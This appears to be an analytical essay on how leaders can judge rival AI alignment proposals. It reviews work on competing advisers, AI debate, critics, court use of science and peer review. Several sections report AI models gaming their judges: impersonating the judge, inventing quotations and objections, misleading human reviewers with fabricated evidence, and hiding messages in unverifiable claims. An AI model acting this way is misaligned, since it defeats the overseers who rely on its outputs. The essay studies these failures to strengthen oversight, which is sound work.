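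The ignorant forecaster cannot get around this by choosing his forecasts cleverly. If his rival knows the true probabilities, the ratio of his score to the rival's averages at most 1 whatever he forecasts, so the chance that he will ever lead by 20 to 1 is at most 1 in 20. He now has to beat a particular true theory, whereas when he was tested alone he could exploit the tester's duty to accept any theory that might be true.

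The comparison assumes that one of the two forecasters is informed. If neither is, the test may only pick the less bad one. It also cannot separate two people whose forecasts are nearly the same. That hardly matters for weather, because a listener could follow either of them, but it matters a great deal for alignment, where two researchers might predict the same behaviour in every safe test and disagree only about what would happen afterwards. One may believe that a model is honest, and the other that it is only behaving well until it has enough power.

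Even so, forecasting contests between rival authors would be cheap and useful. Before the experiments, a company could ask each proposal's author to predict how often models trained by each method would deceive their supervisors. This would give the leader a track record he could read himself, and it would count against authors who are confident but often wrong.

### When competing advocates reveal the truth

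Rivals can also help a leader by bringing him evidence. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied experts who can withhold facts but cannot make them up. A leader with only one expert has to be suspicious. Suppose a proposal has been put through ten tests, and its author can prove how many it passed. An author with ten passes will show them. Anyone who stays silent must therefore have nine or fewer, so an author with nine has a reason to show them, and so on down to one. A leader who understands this will assume that a silent author's proposal passed none.

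This argument holds only if the leader knows which tests exist and knows that the author has run them. If the leader cannot tell whether a test was run, the author can hide a bad result by saying nothing. A leader who treats silence as neutral will also be misled.

Milgrom and Roberts found that competition among experts can protect even a naive leader. The experts' interests must conflict enough that, whenever he is about to make a mistake, at least one expert who knows the facts prefers the decision he would make with full information. That expert then has a reason to produce the missing evidence.

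Someone has to do the work of finding evidence. In *Advocates* (1999), Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole showed why it can be better to employ two partisans than one neutral investigator. Suppose a company can reward people only according to the decision it makes. If it rewards a single investigator when it changes course, he has a reason to stop after finding evidence for one side, or to hide evidence for the other, because evidence for both sides may cancel out and leave the company where it started. Two advocates do not have this conflict, because each gains only by making the case for his own side. On this argument, a company should appoint one team to defend a proposal and another to attack it, and reward the attackers when they stop a bad one.

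Both models depend on the leader's ability to recognise evidence. This is reasonable for a document, a failed test or a photograph. In alignment, an advocate may draw a false conclusion from a real experiment, which the leader cannot check, and the opponent's correction may be just as hard for him to check. Proposals for debate between AI systems face the same difficulty. Competition also does not help if one side has much less money or skill, or if neither side knows the truth.

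### Competition among misaligned AI advisers

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extended this line of work to AI advisers. In its setup, a user, Alice, must choose an action without knowing an important fact about the world. Several AI companies know more than she does, and each wants to influence her choice. Each company first commits to a way of answering her, as it does when it releases an AI model. Alice learns how the models behave, questions them in whatever way helps her most, and then acts.

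No company has to share her aims. Collina and colleagues assume only that some weighted mixture of the companies' aims comes close to hers. If u(a, y) is the value to Alice of action a when the facts are y, and Uᵢ(a, y) is its value to company i, there must be weights wᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, for which

|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every state of the facts. A small ε means a close match. Their example is a doctor who consults AI models sponsored by drug companies. Each company wants patients to recover but also wants to sell its own drugs. If all the relevant companies take part, their commercial biases cancel out in the average, which leaves the patient's interest. The doctor does not need to know the weights.

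Under this assumption, Alice does almost as well as she would with a perfectly aligned adviser. Her expected result falls short by at most 2ε in every Nash equilibrium, meaning whenever no company could gain by changing its model while the others keep theirs. The theorem holds if a perfectly aligned model could have led her to the best action, or if she evaluates all the models and then uses only the best one.

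To prove this, suppose Alice did much worse than she would with an aligned adviser. Any company could switch to answering as that adviser would, and Alice would take advantage of it. In equilibrium no company gains from switching, so the weighted average of their gains cannot be positive. But this average nearly equals Alice's gain, so she could not have gained much, which contradicts the assumption.

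A courtroom example in the paper shows why the advisers have to respond to each other. Two thirds of defendants are guilty, and the judge wants to get every verdict right. The prosecutor always prefers a conviction, especially if the defendant is guilty, and the defence lawyer always prefers an acquittal, especially if the defendant is innocent. Their aims add up to the judge's. If each ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, and the defence lawyer reveals just enough to get half of the guilty acquitted. The judge is then right two thirds of the time, no better than if he convicted everyone. If the lawyers take each other into account, the judge is always right in equilibrium, because any mistake would hurt one of the lawyers, who would then reveal the truth.

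Collina and colleagues tested the assumption with 100 AI personas made by rewording one prompt. The personas scored 1,000 ethical scenarios, and the target was the same model's scores under the original prompt. The best weighted mixture had about 52% less squared error than the best single persona. In a similar test against people's average film ratings, the reduction was 71–75%. A simple average did much worse than the best mixture, and for films it was less accurate than the best single persona. Mixtures of nine language models also matched individual people's answers to opinion polls better than any one model did. These results show that a good mixture can exist when advisers err in different directions. They are weak evidence about the interests of real AI companies, since most of the advisers were variations on a single model.

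In simulations of the competition with up to six advisers and a handful of possible actions, Alice always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees. In most cases, adding just a second adviser helped her considerably.

The theorem compares Alice with someone whose honest adviser has the same information. If nobody knows which alignment proposal is correct, the honest adviser doesn't either, and competition cannot supply the answer. The theorem also assumes that Alice draws the right conclusions from what she hears and knows how good each model's advice is on average. A leader choosing an alignment proposal has no record of how good each model's advice is on the question that matters most.

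Competing for approval can have the opposite effect if the audience cannot check what it hears. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Harmful behaviour such as deception increased in nine out of ten comparisons. In social media posts, for example, one model's rate of disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, although the other model's fell. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. But the models were told to stay truthful, and when real people compared sales pitches, they preferred a trained model's 56% of the time.

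A single public message can also weaken competition. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026), Collina, Goel and colleagues considered many users with different aims. If companies could tailor their models to each user, a version of the original guarantee held for everyone. If each company had to give everyone the same model, the companies could reveal essentially nothing useful in equilibrium, because information that helped one user might lead another to do something the company disliked. A developer that publishes one safety case for ministers, customers and investors may have a similar reason to leave things out. A minister might therefore learn more from private briefings, provided that rival developers brief him too.

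### When all the advisers lean the same way

The guarantee fails if all the advisers have the same bias. In the courtroom example, if a second prosecutor replaced the defence lawyer and both prosecutors stayed silent, the judge would convict everybody, including every innocent defendant. This is an equilibrium because neither prosecutor gains by revealing who is innocent, and adding more prosecutors would not change it. No mixture of the prosecutors' aims comes close to the judge's, because they all prefer convictions.

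Collina and colleagues show that their assumption will probably hold for a large enough group of advisers if each adviser's aims equal Alice's plus independent random errors that average zero. With two actions and two possible states of the world, their formula requires about 254 advisers to be 95% sure that ε is at most 0.1, on a scale where results run from 0 to 1. If every adviser shares an extra preference for one action, adding more advisers does not remove it from the average.

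Advisers on alignment could easily share such a preference. Ten advisers with rival proposals may all want the company to adopt some proposal and release its next model. They have good reason to expose flaws in each other's work, so their competition may help the leader find the best of the ten. But none of them gains by showing that all ten proposals share a fatal flaw and that the company should wait. To hear that argument, the leader needs an adviser who does not lose by making it, such as an outside critic whose pay and career do not depend on the release. A critic who always gained from delay would also be biased, but the leader would at least hear from both sides.

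## Experiments in which weak judges assess expert claims

Researchers have begun to measure how much competing experts help a judge who knows less than they do. Most of the experiments use debate, in which two experts or AI systems argue for opposite answers before the judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. If debate works well enough, a chief executive could listen to two systems argue about an alignment proposal and judge it correctly without understanding most of the research.

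### How a debate narrows a disagreement

Suppose two experts disagree about the result of a calculation with 10,000 steps, and the judge has time to check only one step. He asks each expert for the value halfway through. If their values differ, one of them made a mistake in the first half; otherwise, the mistake is in the second half. The judge keeps halving the disputed part, and after 14 rounds only one step is left, because 2¹⁴ is more than 10,000. He checks that step and learns which expert was wrong. This works because the expert with the wrong answer has to make a false claim in every round, each about a shorter stretch of the calculation.

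Irving and colleagues showed that debate could in theory greatly expand the range of problems a judge can settle. With one expert, a judge who can only make quick checks can settle problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe is much larger. Real debaters are not perfect, so the hope is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

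### Flaws that neither side can find

Halving works because both experts can compute the value at any step. In many arguments, though, an honest expert can tell that the conclusion is wrong but cannot find the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem. A debater splits a question into many smaller ones and answers all but one correctly, and neither debater can feasibly work out which answer is wrong.

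For example, a debater might claim that a certain 600-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two 300-digit primes. He divides the possible divisors up to the number's square root into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a divisor. Exactly one of these claims is false. His opponent can run a quick test showing that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the divisors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. If she has to pick one range to dispute, she has a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing correctly. Cross-examining the first debater won't help, because he doesn't know which range contains a divisor either.

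In this case the judge could run the quick test himself, but most questions have no such test. He also can't reject every long argument in which the opponent fails to find a flaw, since the opponent would find no flaw in a correct argument either. A critic of a safety case could easily be in the opponent's position, with good reason to think the conclusion is wrong but unable to say which of the case's 300 claims is false. An executive who hears the developer answer every specific question will probably side with the developer.

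*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* offers a partial remedy. The opponent gives a probability that each claim is true, instead of having to find the false one. In the example, she could say 99.9% for every range. The first debater then has to pick a claim and say whether her probability is too high or too low, which he cannot do reliably if he doesn't know where the flaw is. Her estimates imply about one false claim in the thousand, which is enough to defeat the argument. The guarantee requires arguments whose conclusions do not depend on tiny changes in these probabilities, and nobody knows how many safety arguments could take that form. It also assumes that trained models would debate nearly as well as possible.

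### Judges who cannot read the story

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with a reading exam. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo read a science-fiction story, usually about 5,000 words long, and argued for different answers to a hard question about it. The judge could not see the story, but a tool marked which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. For comparison, some judges questioned a consultant, a single AI that argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Others had no help. Guessing between the two answers would give 50% accuracy.

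| What the judge had | Human judges correct | AI judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| One consultant | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |
| The whole story | About 89% or more | 93% |

After a debate, the human judges did nearly as well as people who had read the story. They also had a fair idea of when they were right. When Khan and colleagues kept only the verdicts given with at least 75% confidence, about two thirds of the questions remained and 94% of those verdicts were correct. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference.

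Judges reached more accurate verdicts when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate ones when a lone consultant was. Debate improved because the debater with the right answer gained more from the extra skill. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* cautions that the AI judge in the early work believed a consultant about 90% of the time, so it was unusually easy to persuade. But *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) repeated the comparison with a better-calibrated judge, and training models to win debates still raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points.

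Consultancy is probably the more familiar situation for a leader. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one AI model's answer is in the same position as a judge in consultancy. So is an executive whose safety team briefs him on its own proposal.

The quotation tool made the judges' job much easier. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without it, a debater could make up a story in which the wrong answer was right. A company could similarly give its leaders test logs that no advocate can alter. This would stop advocates from inventing results, but they could still misinterpret the real ones.

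In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested whether debate helps when nothing is hidden from the judge. They used nine sets of questions. Some were about articles that the judge could not see, and others were in mathematics, logic, science and similar subjects, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. On the questions about hidden articles, debate also beat leaving the judge unaided, except with the weakest judge, but giving the judge the article worked better still.

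When nothing was hidden from the judges, debate hardly helped. Of the two judges moderately weaker than the debaters, one improved slightly and the other showed no clear change. The weakest judge did better without the debate, perhaps because it could not follow the arguments. Much of the early success of debate may therefore have come from giving judges information, and less from improving their reasoning. Judging an alignment proposal is closer to a task in which nothing is hidden, since the developer can give a minister every document and the minister will still be unable to tell whether the method works.

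Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases in which the AI defended the answer it believed, as a real adviser usually would. The AI was right 71% to 88% of the time, depending on the kind of task. A judge who heard only this AI was about as convinced when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued back, the judge became much better at noticing wrong answers and somewhat worse at accepting right ones. Leike would presumably welcome that trade, since he thinks accepting a wrong answer matters much more than rejecting a right one.

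### When a critic helps

By 2026 researchers had a better idea of why debate works in some cases and fails in others. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave AI judges programming problems and logic puzzles along with a stronger model's answers. Sometimes the stronger model also defended its answer, and sometimes a critic, free to agree or disagree, commented as well. The researchers tried five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge.

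The critic helped in three of the five pairings, where judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. Two conditions held in those three pairings and failed in the other two: the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, judges checked much less themselves once the critic had spoken, and treated its opinion as evidence in itself. Further rounds of rebuttal gave no measurable benefit over a single critique.

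Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a company could easily test for both conditions before relying on a critic. The second condition is a problem for a leader who cannot check technical claims. In these experiments, a good critic could point to an input that made the program fail, and the judge could work through that one case. A leader should therefore ask critics for demonstrations where possible, such as a situation where the supposedly aligned model misbehaves. Critics may be unable to provide one if the failure would appear only in a more powerful system.

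*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with people. In it, 507 participants judged claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Roughly half the participants began with a false belief about the topic, so the experiment could measure whether debate corrected mistakes or only created new ones. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single consultant.

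This is encouraging, but 57.6% is not much better than tossing a coin and far below the 88% in the reading exam. The group that saw debates started ten points lower than the group with a consultant, so part of its gain may have been regression to the mean. With only about a hundred people in each condition, the nine-point difference between the final scores could also be chance. Debate may have helped these participants less than those in the reading exam because they had no tool for verifying quotations.

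Carro and colleagues also compared ways for several judges to reach a decision. When groups of people voted after a debate, with votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss after the debate did not improve accuracy.

AI judges gave mixed results. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Discussion among judges could also do harm. In panels of three copies of one model, a judge that alone had the right answer abandoned it 26% of the time, while one that alone had a wrong answer corrected it only 18% of the time. In panels of different models, lone judges corrected wrong answers more often than they abandoned right ones. Requiring a consensus made panels of identical models less accurate. A board that holds a debate about a safety case would probably do well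 to vote privately before its members talk, though this is a lot to infer from AI panels and a few small groups of people.

### Training critics and the people they persuade

Apart from the one with trained debaters, these experiments used AI models without training them further. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems, rewarding it for answers that a weaker model, acting as judge, accepted. The model improved at first, but then it learned to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all of its answers contained text that impersonated the judge or an imaginary critic. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and the model's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising.

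When Kenton and colleagues trained a critic alongside the model, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy reached 74.7%, compared with a peak of 72.6% without the critic, and did not decline afterwards. A model rewarded directly for correct answers reached 77.3%. Avoiding the decline matters more than gaining the extra two points, because a developer working on a problem with no known answers would not know when to stop training.

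The critic learned to fool the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer objections, which impressed the judge, and it won almost every time until Kenton and colleagues limited its critiques to 150 words. They think training on debate without such restrictions will probably lead to judge hacking by default. With a weaker judge, the critic made up quotations and accused the other side of misreading the problem. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because it was rewarded when the judge rejected a solution. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), the answers improved, but the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections.

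Economic models of advocates favour rewarding one team for attacking a proposal, but these results suggest that the reward needs careful design. A company that pays its critics for every proposal they stop may get long, alarming and partly invented objections. It would do better to pay for objections that investigation confirms, although in alignment the investigation may itself be a fuzzy task.

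### Training on human approval

A model that learns to please its judge may fool people as well. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models with rewards meant to imitate human approval. They then hired 35 people to judge the models' answers to questions about stories, with three minutes for each answer. They also hired 10 students with programming experience to judge the models' programs, with ten minutes for each. The judges could read the story or run the program, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

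Training made the judges approve 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers, but the answers were hardly more correct. The figures below are false acceptance rates, the share of wrong answers that the judges accepted.

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward based on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward based on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
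| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The judges worked at least as hard on the trained models' answers. But those answers contained more convincing invented evidence, and their arguments were more consistent. The wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test that the students wrote for them. Wen and colleagues also tried a method that examines a model's internal workings and detects deliberately planted flaws almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on these unplanned errors.

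Later checks weakened part of this result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered. The program that assigned rewards had not seen the stories, so the model could earn rewards only by sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems in one of the three settings and used a newer model, its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they found no sign that it was fooling the reward program. They did not repeat the experiment with human judges. They also found truncated problems in the programming task but did not rerun it.

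So the experiment is poor evidence that ordinary training on approval makes models misleading. Chandna and colleagues still think approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they question how strong the effect is in practice. The human results still show how badly people can judge answers from a model that has learned to sound right but has no way to find the correct answer. The faulty set-up may even represent alignment better than the one Wen and colleagues intended, because reviewers of a proposal for controlling a superintelligence also have to reward an argument without seeing the facts that would settle it.

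In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people, and checked about 467,000 of the models' factual claims. Special training made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and different instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. These methods also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. The models persuaded people largely by giving them a lot of information, and their accuracy seems to have fallen when they had to supply more. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly argues that optimizing models for reward can make them indifferent to the truth, which leads to empty rhetoric and unverified claims as well as flattery.

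This fits what Khan and colleagues found with consultants. Their debaters became more useful as they became more persuasive, but each debater faced an opponent, and a tool exposed false quotations. Hackenburg's participants heard no opponent and had no such tool. A leader who hears an unusually convincing case for an alignment proposal should find out whether anyone competent has had a chance to answer it.

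### Why an exam is easier than an alignment decision

Experimenters need questions with known answers so that they can measure how often the judges are right. This makes the judges' task easier than choosing an alignment proposal. One of the two answers was usually correct, whereas a leader may have to choose between two wrong proposals, and a debate over them would still produce a winner. The debaters in the reading exam had also read the story, but alignment researchers are arguing about systems that nobody has built yet.

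The models were not deceptive either, except in following instructions to argue for a wrong answer. Developers had trained them to be fairly honest, and Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models. On the other hand, the experiments may underestimate how well people can judge, because a judge with three minutes and a few dollars at stake has much less chance to find a mistake than a government with several months and a staff.

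The comparisons are therefore more useful than the percentages. It is reasonable to expect a lone advocate to also mislead a leader more than two opposed advocates would, provided the opponent knows enough, but there is much less reason to expect a leader to be right 88% of the time. Failures are also sometimes more informative than successes. If discussion leads a panel of identical AI judges to abandon correct answers to simple factual questions, a company shouldn't trust such a panel to assess a safety case.

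### Judges and scientific evidence in court

American trial judges face a problem closer to the leader's. They have real authority, hear from opposing experts and often have to rule on science they never studied. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to check whether scientific evidence is reliable before letting a jury hear it. They may consider whether a theory is testable, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method gives wrong results and how widely specialists accept it. Many states adopted similar rules.

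Margaret Kovera and Bradley McAuliff (2000), in *The Effects of Peer Review and Evidence Quality on Judge Evaluations of Psychological Science*, tested whether judges notice badly designed research. They sent 144 Florida judges a description of a workplace harassment case in which one side wanted to present a psychologist's study. Some judges read about a sound study, and others read about a version that had no control group, a second factor that could explain the result, or an experimenter whose expectations could have influenced it. Kovera and McAuliff also varied whether the study had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

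Neither the flaws nor the peer review clearly affected whether judges would admit the study. Only 17% would have admitted it, so the judges would have kept out most of the sound research along with the flawed research.

Sophia Gatowski and colleagues (2001), in *Asking the Gatekeepers*, surveyed 400 state trial judges about the Supreme Court's criteria. While 91% agreed that judges should screen scientific evidence, only 6% clearly understood falsifiability, the requirement that some possible observation could prove a scientific theory wrong, and only 4% clearly understood error rates. Far more understood peer review (71%) and general acceptance (82%).

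The judges understood the criteria that rely on what other scientists think, but mostly did not understand the ones that would let them examine the evidence themselves. A minister could easily be able to ask whether experts accept a safety case, but not notice that no test result would have counted against it. The survey may make the judges look worse than they are, because people can sometimes use an idea they can't explain. But Kovera and McAuliff's judges did not have to explain anything, and they still missed the flaws. Both studies used hypothetical questions with no opposing lawyer, who might have pointed out the flaws in a real case.

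In *The Effectiveness of Opposing Expert Witnesses for Educating Jurors about Unreliable Expert Evidence* (2008), Levett and Kovera tested whether an opposing expert helps jurors. Mock jurors read a trial transcript in which the defence expert's research was either sound or flawed. In some versions, a prosecution expert criticised the research methods. This criticism made jurors more sceptical of the defence expert whether or not the research was sound, and did not make them better at telling good research from bad. The result is worse for debate than those of most of the AI experiments, and it resembles the pairings in which an AI judge took the critic's disagreement as testimony without checking it.

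Training might help, but a short course probably would not. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (1988), Darrin Lehman, Richard Lempert and Richard Nisbett tested students at the start of graduate school and again two years later, on problems that required noticing things such as a missing comparison group or a small sample, often in everyday situations. Psychology students improved by about 70%, medical students improved less, and law and chemistry students did not improve. The students had chosen their own subjects, so the same training might do less for other people, but the result suggests that people can learn this kind of judgement over years of practice. A company or ministry that cannot wait two years could give a vote on the decision to someone who already has that training.

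## Records of specialists choosing among rival proposals

A leader who gives the decision to specialists needs to know how often specialists choose well. Nobody can measure this directly for alignment, because nobody knows which proposals are correct. But researchers have judged contests, awarded grants and predicted which ideas would work, and later results have shown how good some of those judgements were.

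### How many rivals there are

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, held a contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when people cannot check. In the usual example, an AI guards a diamond, and thieves might tamper with the camera so that the diamond seems safe. The AI might know this. Developers could train a second system, the reporter, to answer questions about what the AI knows, and reward it whenever people judge its answer correct. The reporter might learn to translate the AI's knowledge honestly, or it might instead learn to say whatever a person watching the camera would believe, which earns the same rewards as long as the people are right.

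The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. The organisers wanted a strategy for which they could think of no counterexample, according to *Prizes for ELK proposals*, but to win a prize an entry only had to survive the counterexamples they had already listed. They then described counterexamples to every main family of entries, which together covered about 90% of the submissions. Some of these counterexamples were new, and others were much like those already listed.

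About half of the winning entries proposed some version of rewarding the reporter when its answers help another AI with a task. The simplest way for the reporter to cheat is to hide information for the other AI in the wording of its answers. Entries that blocked this trick won prizes, while the rest received at most an honourable mention. But the organisers then thought of a trick that is harder to block, in which the reporter hides its message in claims that people cannot check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

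This record is more encouraging about specialists' ability to reject proposals than about their ability to accept them. A small group found an objection to nearly every proposal they received. But they wanted a method that would work in the worst case they could imagine, so some of the proposals they objected to might still work on real systems. They were not sure, for example, that their counterexample to one prize-winning approach was computationally feasible. They also admitted to fuzzy judgement calls, slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and mistakes they had no time to correct.

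There were also fewer distinct ideas than entries. The Alignment Research Center had already considered most of the approaches, and had underestimated how similar the proposals would be. If fifty entries share one flaw, a leader has only one chance of finding a correct proposal among them.

Other calls for proposals have also drawn more entries than one person could study. The post *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* describes an earlier contest that received 99 entries over four rounds. The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in July 2025, received more than 800 applications from 42 countries in its first round. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* explains that staff assessed every application and shortlisted 101, from which expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60. AISI later announced in *The Alignment Project* that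 a similar programme was unlikely in 2026.

AISI's staff judged proposals on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. These criteria are sensible for grants, because a project that will probably fail can still be worth funding, but they don't measure whether a method would make a powerful system safe. A funder can also back 60 projects at once, while a company has to choose a few methods to build into its next model.

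The most complete survey of the field is the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, published annually by Arb Research. According to its *Methodology* page, it covers about 70 research agendas and includes 800 links to papers, posts and organisations, up from 300 links in 2024 and 200 in 2023. The surveyors attribute the increase partly to looking harder, and estimate that the field is growing by around 20% a year. They spent about two hours on each agenda and say they mostly captured legible work on legible problems, so a leader who chose only from the survey would mostly miss the less legible work that Wei Dai worries about.

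The survey also shows how easily mistakes get into a document that many people check. Its authors used language models for some simple steps, reviewed the results, and asked about 60 people for comments. After publication, somebody from one of the listed groups pointed out that the titles given for the group's three papers were invented, although the links were correct. The group's entry also listed a critique that did not exist.

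AI is now increasing the number of technical papers much faster than 20% a year. In November 2026 the public list of submissions to STOC 2027, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, contained 1,665 papers, up from about 800 before. The conference's programme committee had said that AI makes it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Machine-learning conferences report similar problems. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues complain of authors who submit many small variations on one theme, and think generative AI has made this worse.

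However, many of the additional papers are good. Feige (2026) observes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that work done almost entirely by AI increasingly matches the quality of papers at the major theory conferences. ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, looked at papers with no author among its reviewers. It rejected a quarter of them without full review and accepted the rest at about half the usual rate. Many contained poor or AI-generated material, but many others were excellent. A leader therefore can't handle the large number of proposals by ignoring unknown authors, who may have written some of the correct ones.

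### Disagreements that experiments may not settle

If two researchers predict the same result for every safe test, those tests cannot show which of them is right. *Disagreements about Alignment* argues that whole research agendas may differ in this way, so the field may not settle on the right ones without deliberate effort. The essay places researchers on a scale from optimism to pessimism. The most optimistic think a method that aligns today's systems will also align much stronger ones, and the most pessimistic think success today is no evidence about those stronger systems.

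Two competent experts can therefore draw very different conclusions from the same experiment. Suppose each gives a method a 50% chance of working on a superhuman system, and the method then passes a hard test on a current model. If the first expert thinks a method that would work on a superhuman system is ten times as likely to pass as one that wouldn't, she should raise her estimate to 91%. If the second thinks both kinds of method are equally likely to pass, he should stay at 50%. A leader who asks about the test will hear from the first expert that it is strong evidence and from the second that it is irrelevant, though neither has made an error in reasoning.

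The leader can at least find out where the experts disagree by asking each one how likely the method was to pass even if it would eventually fail. Few experts publish answers to such questions. The essay distinguishes working within an agenda from examining its foundations. Someone can spend years building better tools for reading a model's internal workings without learning whether anybody could read a system that was trying to hide its thoughts. The essay suggests that researchers state their assumptions openly and that others compete to find faults in them. This would help, but the *Methodology* page describes technical critiques of research agendas as somewhat rare, while acknowledging that it probably missed many.

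### How well experts predict which ideas will work

Experts who examine the same work often reach different verdicts. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, has twice sent some of its submissions to two separate committees. In 2014 the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. They accepted about 22.5% of papers, and if they had chosen that share at random, they would have disagreed on about 35%. Each committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. When the conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed on about 23%, and a second committee would again have replaced about half of the accepted papers.

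Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later compared reviewers' scores with how often the papers were cited. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), they found no correlation among accepted papers, but among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. The reviewers could apparently recognise weak papers but could not tell which of the good ones would matter most. This evidence is only suggestive, because citations are a poor measure of correctness, but it resembles the ELK contest, where the judges were also better at finding faults than at choosing a winner.

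Judging an idea before anyone has tried it seems even harder. In 2024, Chenglei Si and colleagues found that specialists in language processing rated an AI's research ideas as more novel than those of human experts. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), they tested whether the ratings would stay the same once the ideas had been tried. They randomly assigned the ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper about it. Other specialists then scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

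Once the ideas had been carried out, the AI's scores fell significantly more than the human scores on every measure, including novelty, excitement and expected effectiveness. The AI's original lead disappeared, and the human ideas came out ahead on many measures. One likely reason is the optimizer's curse, since the AI had generated thousands of ideas on each topic and an automatic ranking had chosen the ones that looked best. The models were from 2024, so the result is poor evidence about the quality of AI ideas today, but it is better evidence that the reviewers overrated one group of proposals before anyone had carried them out.

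In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues took pairs of methods from published papers, such as two ways of getting past a model's safeguards, and asked human experts and language models to predict which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. On pairs from language processing, 25 experts were right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, also did no better than chance. A model that Wen and colleagues had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs, and that could look up related papers, was right 64.4% of the time on the experts' questions and 77% of the time on the full test.

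The experts' task may have been unusually hard, since ideas that reach publication are seldom obviously bad. But these were ordinary questions about existing models, and the answers were available within months. The trained model shows that prediction is possible with thousands of past outcomes to learn from, but there are none yet for methods of controlling a superintelligence. Under the formula for choosing the highest score, an adviser who chooses correctly between two proposals 64% of the time would find the one correct proposal among ten only about 20% of the time.

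### When benchmarks choose the winner

If experts predict badly, a developer can try all the proposals and measure the results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) did this on a large scale in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. AI agents proposed the methods, and benchmark scores determined which were chosen. The study covered ten kinds of misbehaviour that researchers already know how to measure: sycophancy, deception, hallucination, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document), power seeking, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

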